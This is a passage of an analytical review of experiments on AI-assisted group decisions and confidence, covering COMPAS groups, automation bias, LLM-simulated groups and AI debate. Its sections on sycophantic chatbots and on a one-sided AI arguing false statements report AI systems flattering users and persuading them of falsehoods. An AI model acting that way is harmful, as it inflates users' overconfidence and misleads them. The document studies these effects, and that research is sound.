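In the chat logs, some groups opened with the COMPAS prediction, sometimes with a message as short as "I agree with the machine prediction." Others went through the profile themselves and cited COMPAS as support. One participant argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had been "squeaky clean for 42 years", and added that the machine agreed. Everyone in the chatroom had already seen the prediction, so mentioning it added no new evidence, though it may have made the argument feel stronger.

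COMPAS also served as a tiebreaker. In one group of three, one member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. The third said, "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first, who had been unsure all along, accepted this.

Groups could also drop the machine's answer quickly. In another chat, one member opened by saying that the case "could go either way" and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member disagreed, because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two participants agreed at once.

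Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups fall back on the AI when every member has only a weak opinion, and overrule it when one member has a strong one. This would explain both main findings, because weak disagreements would end in endorsement of the AI, and overrulings would mostly come from groups in which somebody was sure. It remains a conjecture because the researchers picked examples from the logs and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. Some groups never mentioned COMPAS.

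The chatroom may have contributed to groups' endorsement of the AI recommendation. Its first message always came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated the COMPAS prediction. Groups therefore saw the prediction at least twice before discussion began, while individuals, who had no chatroom, saw it once.

### Does voting explain the difference?

Suppose each group member endorses the advice independently 60 per cent of the time, as often as the individuals did. As with the officials in the earlier example, majority voting in groups of three would then raise endorsement, here to 64.8 per cent. That is well below the 73 per cent observed.

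But only 49 of the 92 groups had three members. The other 43 had two, because one member had dropped out or the researchers had removed them for inactivity. A pair that splits has no majority. If split pairs always follow the AI, a pair rejects the advice only when both members reject it, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and endorses it the other 84 per cent. Averaging 49 trios at 64.8 per cent and 43 pairs at 84 per cent gives about 74 per cent.

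The same calculation does nearly as well when it treats right and wrong advice separately:

| Percentage endorsed | Individuals, observed | Groups, predicted | Groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advice | 60 | 74 | 73 |
| Right advice | 63 | 77 | 76 |
| Wrong advice | 53 | 65 | 68 |

The match is partly luck, because with 93 individuals the true individual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 65 per cent, and the prediction depends on that rate. Members of a group also look at the same profile, so their private choices won't be fully independent. For example, if 80 per cent of people found the advice convincing in half the cases and 40 per cent did in the other half, the predicted figure would fall from 74 to 71 per cent.

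The tiebreaking rule matters most. If split pairs tossed a coin, pairs overall would endorse the advice 60 per cent of the time, and the average for all groups would be only 63 per cent. The average would reach 73 per cent if nearly every split pair followed the AI, or if three quarters of them did and a lone supporter of the AI in a trio also prevailed about a third of the time. The group that disagreed about the car thief had three members, so at least one trio used the program to end an argument.

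Majority voting can produce the 13-point gap between groups and individuals if groups also habitually let the AI settle disagreements, but not on its own. The gap is therefore weak evidence that discussion makes people trust AI advice more. If this explanation is right, pairs should have endorsed COMPAS far more often than trios, which would be easy to check with the original data.

The calculation might also explain some of the pattern in confidence. Under the tiebreaking rule, a pair overrules the AI only when both members had already rejected its advice. More than half of the pair's endorsements (48 out of 84) begin as disagreements, so one member has to give up their own answer. It would be unsurprising if pairs were surer than individuals when they overruled the AI, but no surer when they endorsed it. Majority voting in trios predicts no such difference, so this can be only a partial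 explanation.

### Diverse groups and other loose ends

One of the experiment's findings doesn't fit the tiebreaker explanation well. When they signed up, participants judged eight nearly identical defendants who differed mainly in race and in the seriousness of the charge. Chiang and colleagues used these answers to work out how much each factor swayed each person, and in which direction. They called a group diverse if even its two most similar members tended to lean in opposite directions.

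The 13 diverse groups endorsed COMPAS in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79 groups, but were no more accurate. If groups let the AI settle their disagreements, those whose members disagree most should have followed it more often.

The researchers' definition of diversity makes this even more surprising. A pair counts as diverse if it passes one comparison, while a trio must pass all three. If people's leanings were random, half of all pairs would qualify but only one trio in sixteen. The diverse groups were therefore probably mostly pairs, which should endorse the advice 84 per cent of the time under the tiebreaking rule. Thirteen groups are too few to refute the rule, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this exploratory analysis, but it suggests that some groups responded to disagreement by examining the case more closely.

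The experiment had no groups without AI, and it didn't ask members for private answers after they saw the COMPAS prediction but before they talked. Their only earlier answers concerned other defendants, so nobody can tell who changed their mind.

Assignment was also not fully random. The researchers had assigned 22 of the 93 individuals to groups, but moved them after they waited more than five minutes for teammates. They also removed group members who did nothing for two minutes, so the people left in groups may have been more attentive. Participants in the two conditions had performed similarly on the practice cases, which makes a large bias unlikely.

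### Teams that were harder to mislead

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reports a different result. The researchers gave 46 master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles, with help from what looked like a chatbot but only showed answers and explanations the researchers had already written. Thirteen answers were correct and six were wrong. The first nine were all correct so that the students would come to trust the chatbot.

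Every student first answered each puzzle alone and without help. Twenty-two students then saw the chatbot's answer and made a final decision by themselves. The rest worked in teams of four that each had to give one answer. The students who decided alone got 69.14 per cent of the puzzles right, almost the same as the chatbot's 68.42 per cent. Teams got 78.95 per cent right if they saw the advice before talking and 75 per cent if they saw it after an initial discussion.

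Natali and colleagues also measured automation bias, which here means abandoning a right answer for a wrong one after wrong advice. A chart in their paper shows less of it in teams than among students working alone. Teams were about as likely as individuals to keep a wrong answer after right advice, so they weren't just more stubborn. Trust in the AI rose among both teams and individuals, and team members reported significantly more of it at the end.

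The paper reports six teams, although its error counts and test statistics fit seven. With so few teams, one or two talented puzzle-solvers could have changed the results. Neither type of team beat the chatbot by a statistically significant margin.

Voting could account for the teams' accuracy too. The teams got about 77 per cent of the puzzles right overall. A group of four people who are each right 69 per cent of the time would also be right about 77 per cent of the time if they voted independently and settled ties at random.

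The conflict with the COMPAS experiment may therefore be smaller than it looks, because voting strengthens whatever most individuals already do. People who worked alone with COMPAS accepted its wrong advice slightly more than half the time, so groups that voted would accept it more often than individuals do. Voting would have the opposite effect on the student teams if most students could spot the chatbot's mistakes on their own. Checking this would require knowing how often the individual students accepted each wrong answer.

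The tasks also differ in whether anyone can demonstrate the right answer, which probably matters. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, much as with the bat and ball problem, but nobody in a chatroom can prove whether a stranger will commit a crime in the next two years.

The two studies also used different measures. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong prediction that a group endorsed, including those its members would have made without COMPAS. Natali and colleagues measured automation bias, which covers only cases where people began with the right answer. Teams that saw the advice before talking had no initial team answer, so Natali and colleagues used an average of the members' private answers, weighted by confidence.

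Students rated their confidence only with their first private answers, before the chatbot's answer appeared, so neither measure shows whether the teams became surer of the advice.

### A second pair of eyes in the cockpit

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied whether a colleague protects people from automated errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, and Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes such an experiment in detail. In it, 144 students performed tasks based on flying an airliner, with 48 working alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews.

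Participants had to keep a symbol on a moving target, respond to points on a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid signaled when to act. It was wrong six times, for example when it signaled that a gauge had entered the red zone and the gauge showed that it hadn't. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

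On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six events the aid failed to report. A second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

If two people each checked the instruments independently, missed just over half of the six wrong instructions, and spoke up about the rest, they would both miss only about 1.8 of them. The second crew member seems to have added much less than an independent check would. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Another is that the co-pilot was busy with the 75 multiplication problems the experimenters had also handed out.

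We can't learn much about discussion from these crews, because the pilot and co-pilot never had to agree on a decision. The co-pilot could help monitor the instruments, but only the pilot pressed the buttons. Skitka also didn't measure how sure crews were that an instruction was right. A companion study found similar errors among professional pilots in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots to compare them with.

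Still, the result is a useful contrast to the puzzle experiment. People in both studies could have caught the AI's mistakes, and the crews needed only to glance at a gauge to see that an instruction was wrong. The students had one or two minutes set aside to consider the advice together, depending on when they saw it, whereas the crews had to notice that something needed checking while doing other work.

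### Less confidence with better work

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2024 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, varied both teamwork and AI use, which Chiang and colleagues did not do. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each individual or pair spent a day developing a solution to a real problem in their part of the business, and experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the results.

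Pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of individuals without AI. Against the same baseline, solutions were 0.37 standard deviations better for individuals with AI and 0.39 better for pairs with AI.

After submitting their work, participants said whether they expected it to rank in the top 10 per cent. People who had used AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to say yes than people who had worked alone without AI. Yet about 15 per cent of solutions from pairs with AI ranked in the top 10 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent of those from individuals without AI. This combination of lower confidence and better performance is the reverse of confidence inflation.

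This is only indirect evidence about shared recommendations. The 9.2-point figure combines people who used AI alone with people who used it in pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of discussing AI output with a colleague. Participants also ranked themselves against others, so someone who thought their own proposal was excellent might not have ranked themselves highly if they expected everyone else's to be excellent too. The tool helped people generate ideas, so pairs had no single piece of advice to endorse or reject.

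AI users were also worse at judging their own ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 20 per cent. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that chatbots tend to affirm what users say, which may have made people too attached to their initial ideas. If flattery were the main cause, though, AI users would probably have predicted higher rankings for themselves. The paper also suggests that people may understand an idea less deeply when an AI helped to develop it, which fits the lower confidence better.

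### AI members and simulated members

Most newer group experiments study AI systems that take part in the conversation as facilitators, teammates or devil's advocates, so they don't fill the gap. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which 127 participants from Chinese universities had to reach shared descriptions of abstract figures. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents from zero to 75 per cent. In two further conditions, they kept it at a third and made the agents either quick to adopt other descriptions or inclined to keep their own. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member* (2026) also treats AI as an active participant, and suggests that it can reduce people's decision-making biases.

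An AI teammate can answer objections, change its position and bring up new arguments during the discussion, while a shared recommendation such as a COMPAS prediction stays the same. Members who defer to an AI teammate may be responding to how often it speaks as much as to its advice.

Using language models to play the human members would make groups easier to assemble, since simulated members don't drop out. Chiang and colleagues screened more than 1,400 people to get 326 participants, and nearly half of their groups still had only two members. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) gave each language model a real participant's self-reported background and instructed it to behave as that person would in a group of four that had to elect a leader.

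Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether groups of AI agents agree about as often as human groups. Shao used records of 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle that most people get wrong. People see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Shao replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

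About a fifth of the human participants never wrote anything, which complicates the comparison. Between 24 and 57 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on how one treats these silent members. The fairest comparison may be with the 45 groups in which every human spoke, of which 51.1 per cent reached full agreement. Simulated versions of the same 45 groups did so 85.2 per cent of the time with the model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6 per cent in its reasoning mode.

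The agents' agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model could not just recall the famous solution. In reasoning mode, nearly all the groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Much of this consensus didn't come from discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, groups in reasoning mode still gave unanimous answers 91 per cent of the time, probably because every member was a copy of the same model and reasoned its way to the same answer. Discussion mattered far more in chat mode, where agreement rose from 31 per cent with hidden messages to 87 per cent with visible ones.

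Shao tested one puzzle and mainly one model, though a model from another developer also agreed more often than the human groups did. None of these agents had received an AI recommendation. Adding one would probably make the problem worse, because copies of one model would be judging advice they might well have given themselves. They could endorse it almost unanimously for reasons unrelated to how people respond to advice or to each other. A simulation of the COMPAS experiment would be especially unreliable, because the experiment's result seems to depend on how often group members disagree and how they respond when they do.

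## Does the extra confidence come from the AI or from the discussion?

People often become more confident after reading AI advice, before they discuss it with anyone. In one experiment, confidence rose after people read AI arguments and rose again after they discussed them, but accuracy improved only after the reading. However, those participants had read arguments for both sides of a question, so they had no single recommendation to follow.

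Chiang and colleagues found that groups were not measurably more confident than individuals who received the same advice, but their experiment can't show how much the advice itself had already raised confidence.

### Picking up the AI's confidence

Many AI systems state how confident they are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether this changes how confident people are in themselves. They asked 270 Americans to predict, from eight facts such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI, and then 40 more alone. The AI's average confidence (80.4 per cent) closely matched its accuracy (80 per cent). Participants' own answers were right about 64 per cent of the time, with no significant change between stages.

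Even when working with the AI, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw its prediction for that case. Their confidence still moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's average confidence, and some of the effect remained after the AI was gone. The AI's role made no significant difference, and confidence shifted even when the AI made every decision and participants only watched.

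Some people became more confident and others less, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the AI did not simply make everyone surer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the middle next time anyway. That tendency alone would not bring the whole group closer to 80.4 per cent, but practice might. Some participants may have grown more confident just by getting used to the task, and nobody did all 120 cases without AI to provide a comparison.

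Moving towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse for 201 of the 270 participants. While working with the AI, they were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so the movement widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the same movement improved their calibration.

In the version where the AI acted as an adviser, participants also made a final decision after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence in these decisions differed from the AI's by only 3 points, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This may have been reasonable, because they ended up agreeing with the AI in 88 per cent of cases, and anyone who adopts both the answer and the confidence of a well-calibrated adviser will be well calibrated too. But it is a mistake to stay that confident in answers given without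 the AI's advice.

Silver and colleagues found that discussion helps most when the members who know more are also more confident. If everyone picks up the same confidence from the same AI, confidence no longer indicates who knows more. Before using the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. The first correlation was already small and the drop could be due to chance, but a drop like this would make a group's discussion less useful.

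### Advice without a stated confidence

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) included the comparison that Li and colleagues lacked by randomly assigning 300 people to plan events, such as a camping trip or a dinner party, with or without advice from ChatGPT. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after planning each event.

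In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people with AI advice were on average no more confident in themselves after the task than people without it. Their confidence after the task followed their confidence before it less closely, with a slope of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for people without advice. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that AI advice boosts people's confidence in themselves.

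These slopes predict that someone who starts one standard deviation less confident than average will end up 0.11 standard deviations more confident with advice than without it, while someone who starts one standard deviation above average will end up 0.11 standard deviations less confident. Advice therefore seems to have brought people's confidence closer together without raising the average, much as the income predictions did. The effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042).

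Advice increased people's confidence in the AI. It also made their plans more complete, raising the share of steps from a model answer that they included from 44 to 56 per cent. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the AI's output, and people who received it included 18 per cent of those steps, compared with 25 per cent for people without advice. Average confidence was no different with advice than without it.

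In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people could choose whether to ask for advice. Those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves than those who asked. They may have been reassured that they could manage alone, or wanted to justify their choice. The second possibility resembles Heath and Gonzalez's idea that people become surer by constructing reasons. Because the choice itself may affect confidence, an experiment that lets people choose whether to use AI can't isolate the effect of its advice.

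Unlike in the income experiment, advice did not affect people's confidence in planning a later event without AI. However, these participants had received advice on only two events, whereas those in the income experiment had seen 40 confidence percentages in a row.

### Do several AIs make people surer than one?

If agreement makes people confident, several AI advisers might raise confidence more than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 crowdworkers in Japan. Each person worked alone on 50 cases from one of three tasks: predicting income, reoffending, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Every AI was right in 70 per cent of cases and explained its prediction.

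Confidence rose after the advice in most conditions, but the rise was not larger with more AIs. Among people judging speed dates, confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose by 0.31 points after advice from one AI, 0.13 after advice from three and 0.21 after advice from five. Among people predicting reoffending, the rise from 3.59 to 3.64 with five AIs was not statistically significant.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the rise in confidence to the advice. But everyone received advice, so some of the rise could have come from answering a second time. Some of it may also have been justified by better accuracy. Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time across the three tasks, and their final answers about income were right 71 per cent of the time with one AI and 74 per cent with three. Accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one.

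Larger panels can disagree, which may explain why they didn't make people more confident. People responded strongly when the AIs agreed, even on a wrong answer. The table shows how often people kept their own correct answer when most of a three-AI panel was wrong.

| Task | Two of three AIs wrong | All three AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 75% | 42% |
| Speed dating | 65% | 32% |

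Although there were several AIs, they were not fully independent, because they all came from one larger model trained on the same set of cases. Colleagues who each repeat the same AI's answer could have a similar effect on someone who disagrees, but these participants knew they were hearing from AIs, not people.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

In these experiments, the AI didn't adapt its answer to what the person already believed, although chatbots often do. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) studied flattering chatbots in three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. They concluded that chatbots that validate people's views can make those views more extreme and leave people overconfident.

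A person can therefore shift towards an extreme without meeting a group. Similarly, in experiments by Baron and colleagues, people's opinions became more extreme after another person agreed with them.

"Overconfidence" here includes overrating oneself relative to other people, as PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in personal conflicts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, those who used a flattering AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Across the 11 models they examined, AI endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

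Flattery from an AI should matter less when everyone reads the same recommendation than when members consult a chatbot separately, because one answer can't match the views of members who disagree. After separate consultations, each member may join the discussion with a stronger version of their own view, which would push a like-minded group towards an extreme and a divided group further apart. A shared answer can still be biased if the member who asked the question revealed which answer they hoped for.

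### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment that directly compared AI advice with discussion. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and were asked to forecast it a month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half discussed the share with their peers.

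The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied too heavily on past trends and lacked the emotional caution people bring to a conversation about money, and that executives trusted it as an authority.

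The executives either used ChatGPT alone or talked to each other without AI. The results therefore can't show how discussing an AI recommendation affects confidence, even if they seem to suggest that the AI inflates confidence and discussion reduces it. Discussing ChatGPT's answer might have made the executives doubt it. They might equally have found that everyone now agreed the price would rise, and taken that as confirmation.

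The evidence on accuracy is also much weaker than one would expect from 300 participants, because every forecast was about one share over one month. Suppose the price starts at $100, and the ChatGPT users expect $110 on average while the others expect $102. The others' forecasts would be more accurate if the price ended at $101, but the ChatGPT users' would be if it ended at $115. Recruiting another thousand executives would show more precisely how ChatGPT changed their forecasts, but not whether those changes usually improve accuracy.

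The choice of share may also have made this result more likely. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers picked Nvidia because its price had risen so much. A chatbot that extrapolates past trends will give especially optimistic forecasts for such a share. For a company whose price had been falling, the same extrapolation could have made people too pessimistic.

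The peer discussions are still interesting because talking usually makes people more confident. But a cautious forecast can also be a confident one, since someone can be very sure that a price will barely move.

### Reading both sides, then talking

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, come closer to separating the two steps because they measured the same people's confidence before and after discussion. They studied a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right.

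Participants first chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair was about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, while the false one was that it funded research into them but decided they weren't viable. The false statements were plausible enough that people did little better than guessing at first.

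Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, and gave their answer and confidence again. Next, groups of two to four participants discussed the question in a chatroom for 3 to 10 minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, and the group did not have to agree. Afterwards, everyone gave a third answer and confidence rating on their own, so nobody had to defend a position in front of the others.

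Accuracy rose from 52 per cent (66 of 127 people) to 63 per cent (80 people) after the debate, and was 62 per cent (79 people) after the discussion. During the discussion, six people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and seven switched the other way.

Average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 66 after it and 71 after the discussion. The debate raised confidence by about 9 points and accuracy by 11, while the discussion raised confidence by about 5 points without improving accuracy. Confidence therefore inflated during the discussion, but the ratings can't be used to measure how overconfident people were overall, because people weren't giving estimates of their chance of being right.

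This is especially clear among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They were right 48 per cent of the time after the debate, and discussion didn't change that. But their confidence rose from 63 to 68 during the discussion, about as much as everyone else's.

These figures don't prove that discussion caused the rise. Carro and colleagues report a significance test for the rise in confidence from the first answer to the last, but not for the discussion step on its own. No participants gave a third answer without discussing the question first, so more time to think might have had the same effect.

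Another part of their experiment strengthens this doubt. After reading a debate, 105 people entered a chatroom with two AIs, each arguing for one of the statements. Their confidence rose from 71 to 76 in the chatroom, almost exactly as much as it did among people talking to each other. The 5-point rise may therefore come from going over the arguments again, whoever provides them. Neither group had been told whether they would be talking to people or to AIs, which may also have made the two chats more alike.

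### Hearing only one side

When a group shares an AI recommendation, everyone sees the same answer, so a wrong recommendation pushes the whole group in the wrong direction. In an AI debate, everyone sees a case for the right answer and a case for the wrong one. People can still be misled if the wrong answer is argued better, but they have no AI verdict to endorse, and members of a group may come away with different opinions.

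Carro and colleagues also tested one-sided advice. Eighty people each questioned a single AI, which argued for the statement researchers had assigned it, whether true or false. This is closer to a recommendation, though participants chose their own questions and so didn't all read the same text. They answered before and after the exchange and never discussed the question with each other.

| Condition | Percentage correct | Average confidence |
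|---|---|---|
| One-sided AI, alone | 51 → 49 | 57 → 73 |
| AI debate, alone | 41 → 58 | 58 → 68 |
| AI debate, then discussion with people | 52 → 63 → 62 | 56 → 66 → 71 |
| AI debate, then chat with two AIs | 50 → 54 → 57 | 63 → 71 → 76 |

One-sided advice raised confidence by 16 points, more than the debate and the group discussion combined, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. A person working alone with an AI can evidently become much more confident without becoming more accurate.

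One-sided advice didn't improve accuracy because about as many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one (18) as from a wrong answer to a right one (16). This was presumably because the AI was about as persuasive when it argued for a false statement as for a true one. After reading a debate alone, 19 people switched to the right answer and only four to the wrong one.

The one-sided AI was much less reliable than most people would expect a real adviser to be. The researchers told it to argue for both true and false statements, whereas COMPAS and the income model were built to predict the right answer. If an AI were right nine times in ten, a 16-point rise in confidence might be fully justified. The experiment shows that a persuasive argument can make people more confident even when it doesn't indicate what is true.

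### Would voting have been better than talking?

Carro and colleagues report that voting improved accuracy more than discussion did. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their individual answers as votes. The majority was right in 43 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 46 and 65 per cent.

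Most of this apparent advantage comes from majority rule, which magnifies differences in individual accuracy when that accuracy is near 50 per cent. The debate improved these voters' individual accuracy by 13 points, and majority voting increased that gain to 19 points.

The final figures are also hard to compare, because the 62.5 per cent for voting is a share of groups and the 62 per cent for discussion is a share of people. A fair test would compare the accuracy of a majority vote taken after discussion with that of a silent vote. Giving confident people more weight produced the right answer in only two more groups out of 72.

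Still, people's confidence after reading a debate was a useful guide to whether their answers were right. Among those who had read one alone or were about to discuss it with others, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of answers given with confidence of at least 75. A group could therefore use its members' confidence ratings to help judge which answers were more likely to be right, provided it collected them before the discussion raised everyone's confidence by a similar amount.

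Another possible advantage of a silent vote is that members can't talk themselves into greater certainty, though they may still become surer when they learn the result. This experiment couldn't test that, because the 72 groups existed only in the analysis and nobody learned how the others had answered.

### Dividing the rise between them

None of these experiments had all four of the conditions needed to separate the effects of AI advice and discussion.

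| Experiment | Alone, no AI | Alone, with AI | Discussion, no AI | Discussion, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same people, at other stages | Yes | – | – |
| Colombatto and colleagues, random assignment | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | – | Yes | – | – |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Carro and colleagues, one-sided AI | – | Yes | – | – |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | – | Yes | – | Yes |
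| Chiang and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The event-planning experiment gives the cleanest estimate of what AI advice adds, because it randomly assigned people to work with or without it. On average, the advice added nothing to their confidence in themselves. The 16-point rise after one-sided advice is much larger, but it includes any confidence people gained from taking a second look. The two results may differ because the one-sided advice was meant to persuade people, while the event-planning advice was just a list of steps for a camping trip.

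The best estimates of how much discussion raises confidence range from no detectable effect, in the COMPAS groups, to about 5 points on a 100-point scale, after the AI debates. The higher figure is probably too high because it also includes the effect of answering a third time.

Discussion could add more confidence after one-sided AI advice than it did after the debates, if group members treat their agreement with one another as independent support for the AI's answer. People who have read a debate may still disagree when they start talking, but people who have all heard the same one-sided case are more likely to agree from the start. In Koriat's line-judging experiment, pairs who already agreed became surer after only a few seconds of talk. Carro and colleagues could test this by having people discuss the one-sided AI's case before they answer again.

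## What keeps a group's confidence in line with the quality of the advice?

Researchers have tried several ways to make people think harder about AI advice or about each other's opinions. Some of these methods led to better decisions, but nobody has shown that any of them keeps a group's confidence in line with the quality of a shared AI recommendation. The group experiments could hardly have shown this, because members weren't asked how sure they were of each decision.

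Lowering a group's confidence in AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 70 cases out of 100, and a group is 90 per cent confident in its advice every time. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower that to 70 per cent every time. The group's confidence would then match the AI's overall accuracy, but the group still wouldn't know which 30 recommendations to reject, and it would be less sure of the 70 it should accept. A better remedy might leave the group 82 per cent confident in right advice and 42 per cent confident in wrong advice. Its average confidence would still be 70 per cent, but it would have a reason to reject the wrong advice.

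### Arguing with the AI or with the majority

A devil's advocate argues against a position so that the group examines it more carefully. People are often unconvincing in this role because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying their teammates. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test a language model, GPT-3.5, as devil's advocate in groups that shared an AI recommendation.

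As in the team's COMPAS experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The 350 participants were in 120 groups of two or three. They saw predictions from RiskComp, a program the researchers had trained on data that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes. In the experiment, RiskComp's predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others, or about 56 per cent overall. Participants had reason to overrate it, because it had been right 75 per cent of the time in the practice cases, which left out the defendants it predicted least accurately.

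Members first made a prediction alone, then saw RiskComp's prediction and discussed the case. Each member then made a final prediction, and the majority decided. The devil's advocate argued against RiskComp's prediction in some groups and against the majority's initial prediction in others. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout, challenging members whose reasoning supported the prediction it opposed.

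Only the devil's advocate that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. The evidence for it is weak, since *p* was 0.047 and Chiang and colleagues ran 12 tests, comparing four versions of the devil's advocate with the control groups on three outcomes. If those tests were independent and no version had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46 per cent.

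No version significantly reduced over-reliance. Criticizing RiskComp only at the start seemed to make groups follow its correct advice slightly more often, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.062). The more accurate groups improved mostly on the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on, rather than those it predicted least accurately.

A language model that argued against the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that it wasn't persuasive enough, or that its challenges made members less confident and less willing to talk. Another possible reason is that there were only two answers to choose from. Whenever the majority disagreed with RiskComp, this devil's advocate had to argue for RiskComp, so it would have defended some wrong advice that the group was about to reject.

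A devil's advocate that always argues against the AI has a different weakness. It objects to right and wrong advice alike, so its objections are no evidence that the advice is wrong. It can help only by getting members to look at the case again. In this experiment, it argued against correct advice about 56 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right in 95 per cent of cases, that share would rise to 95 per cent, and a group that took the objections seriously would mostly learn to doubt good advice.

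Members rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration similarly with and without a devil's advocate. But members of the groups that argued with it about RiskComp throughout rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. They gave themselves 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups where the devil's advocate criticized RiskComp only at the start. They also rated their teammates' information less useful than control group members did (3.82 against 4.41).

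These performance ratings are the closest the experiment came to measuring confidence. Each person gave a single rating covering all eight cases, so the ratings can't show whether members doubted their wrong decisions more than their right ones.

### When the person who disagrees is outranked

A member who notices a mistake in the AI's advice may keep quiet if the others have more power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI can make it easier to disagree. They randomly assigned 48 people in South Korea to 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to choose someone to promote and a company to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards an ambitious one. The juniors believed that the seniors could withhold a quarter of their pay.

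Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted an argument against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. Members were more satisfied with both the discussion and its outcome when the AI took part. They rated their satisfaction with the outcome 5.89 out of 7, compared with 5.31 without the AI. They didn't feel significantly safer disagreeing, and their workload didn't change significantly.

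*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second approach in a study of 24 groups. In half of the groups, the junior could privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own among its usual counterarguments. The seniors didn't know about this. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

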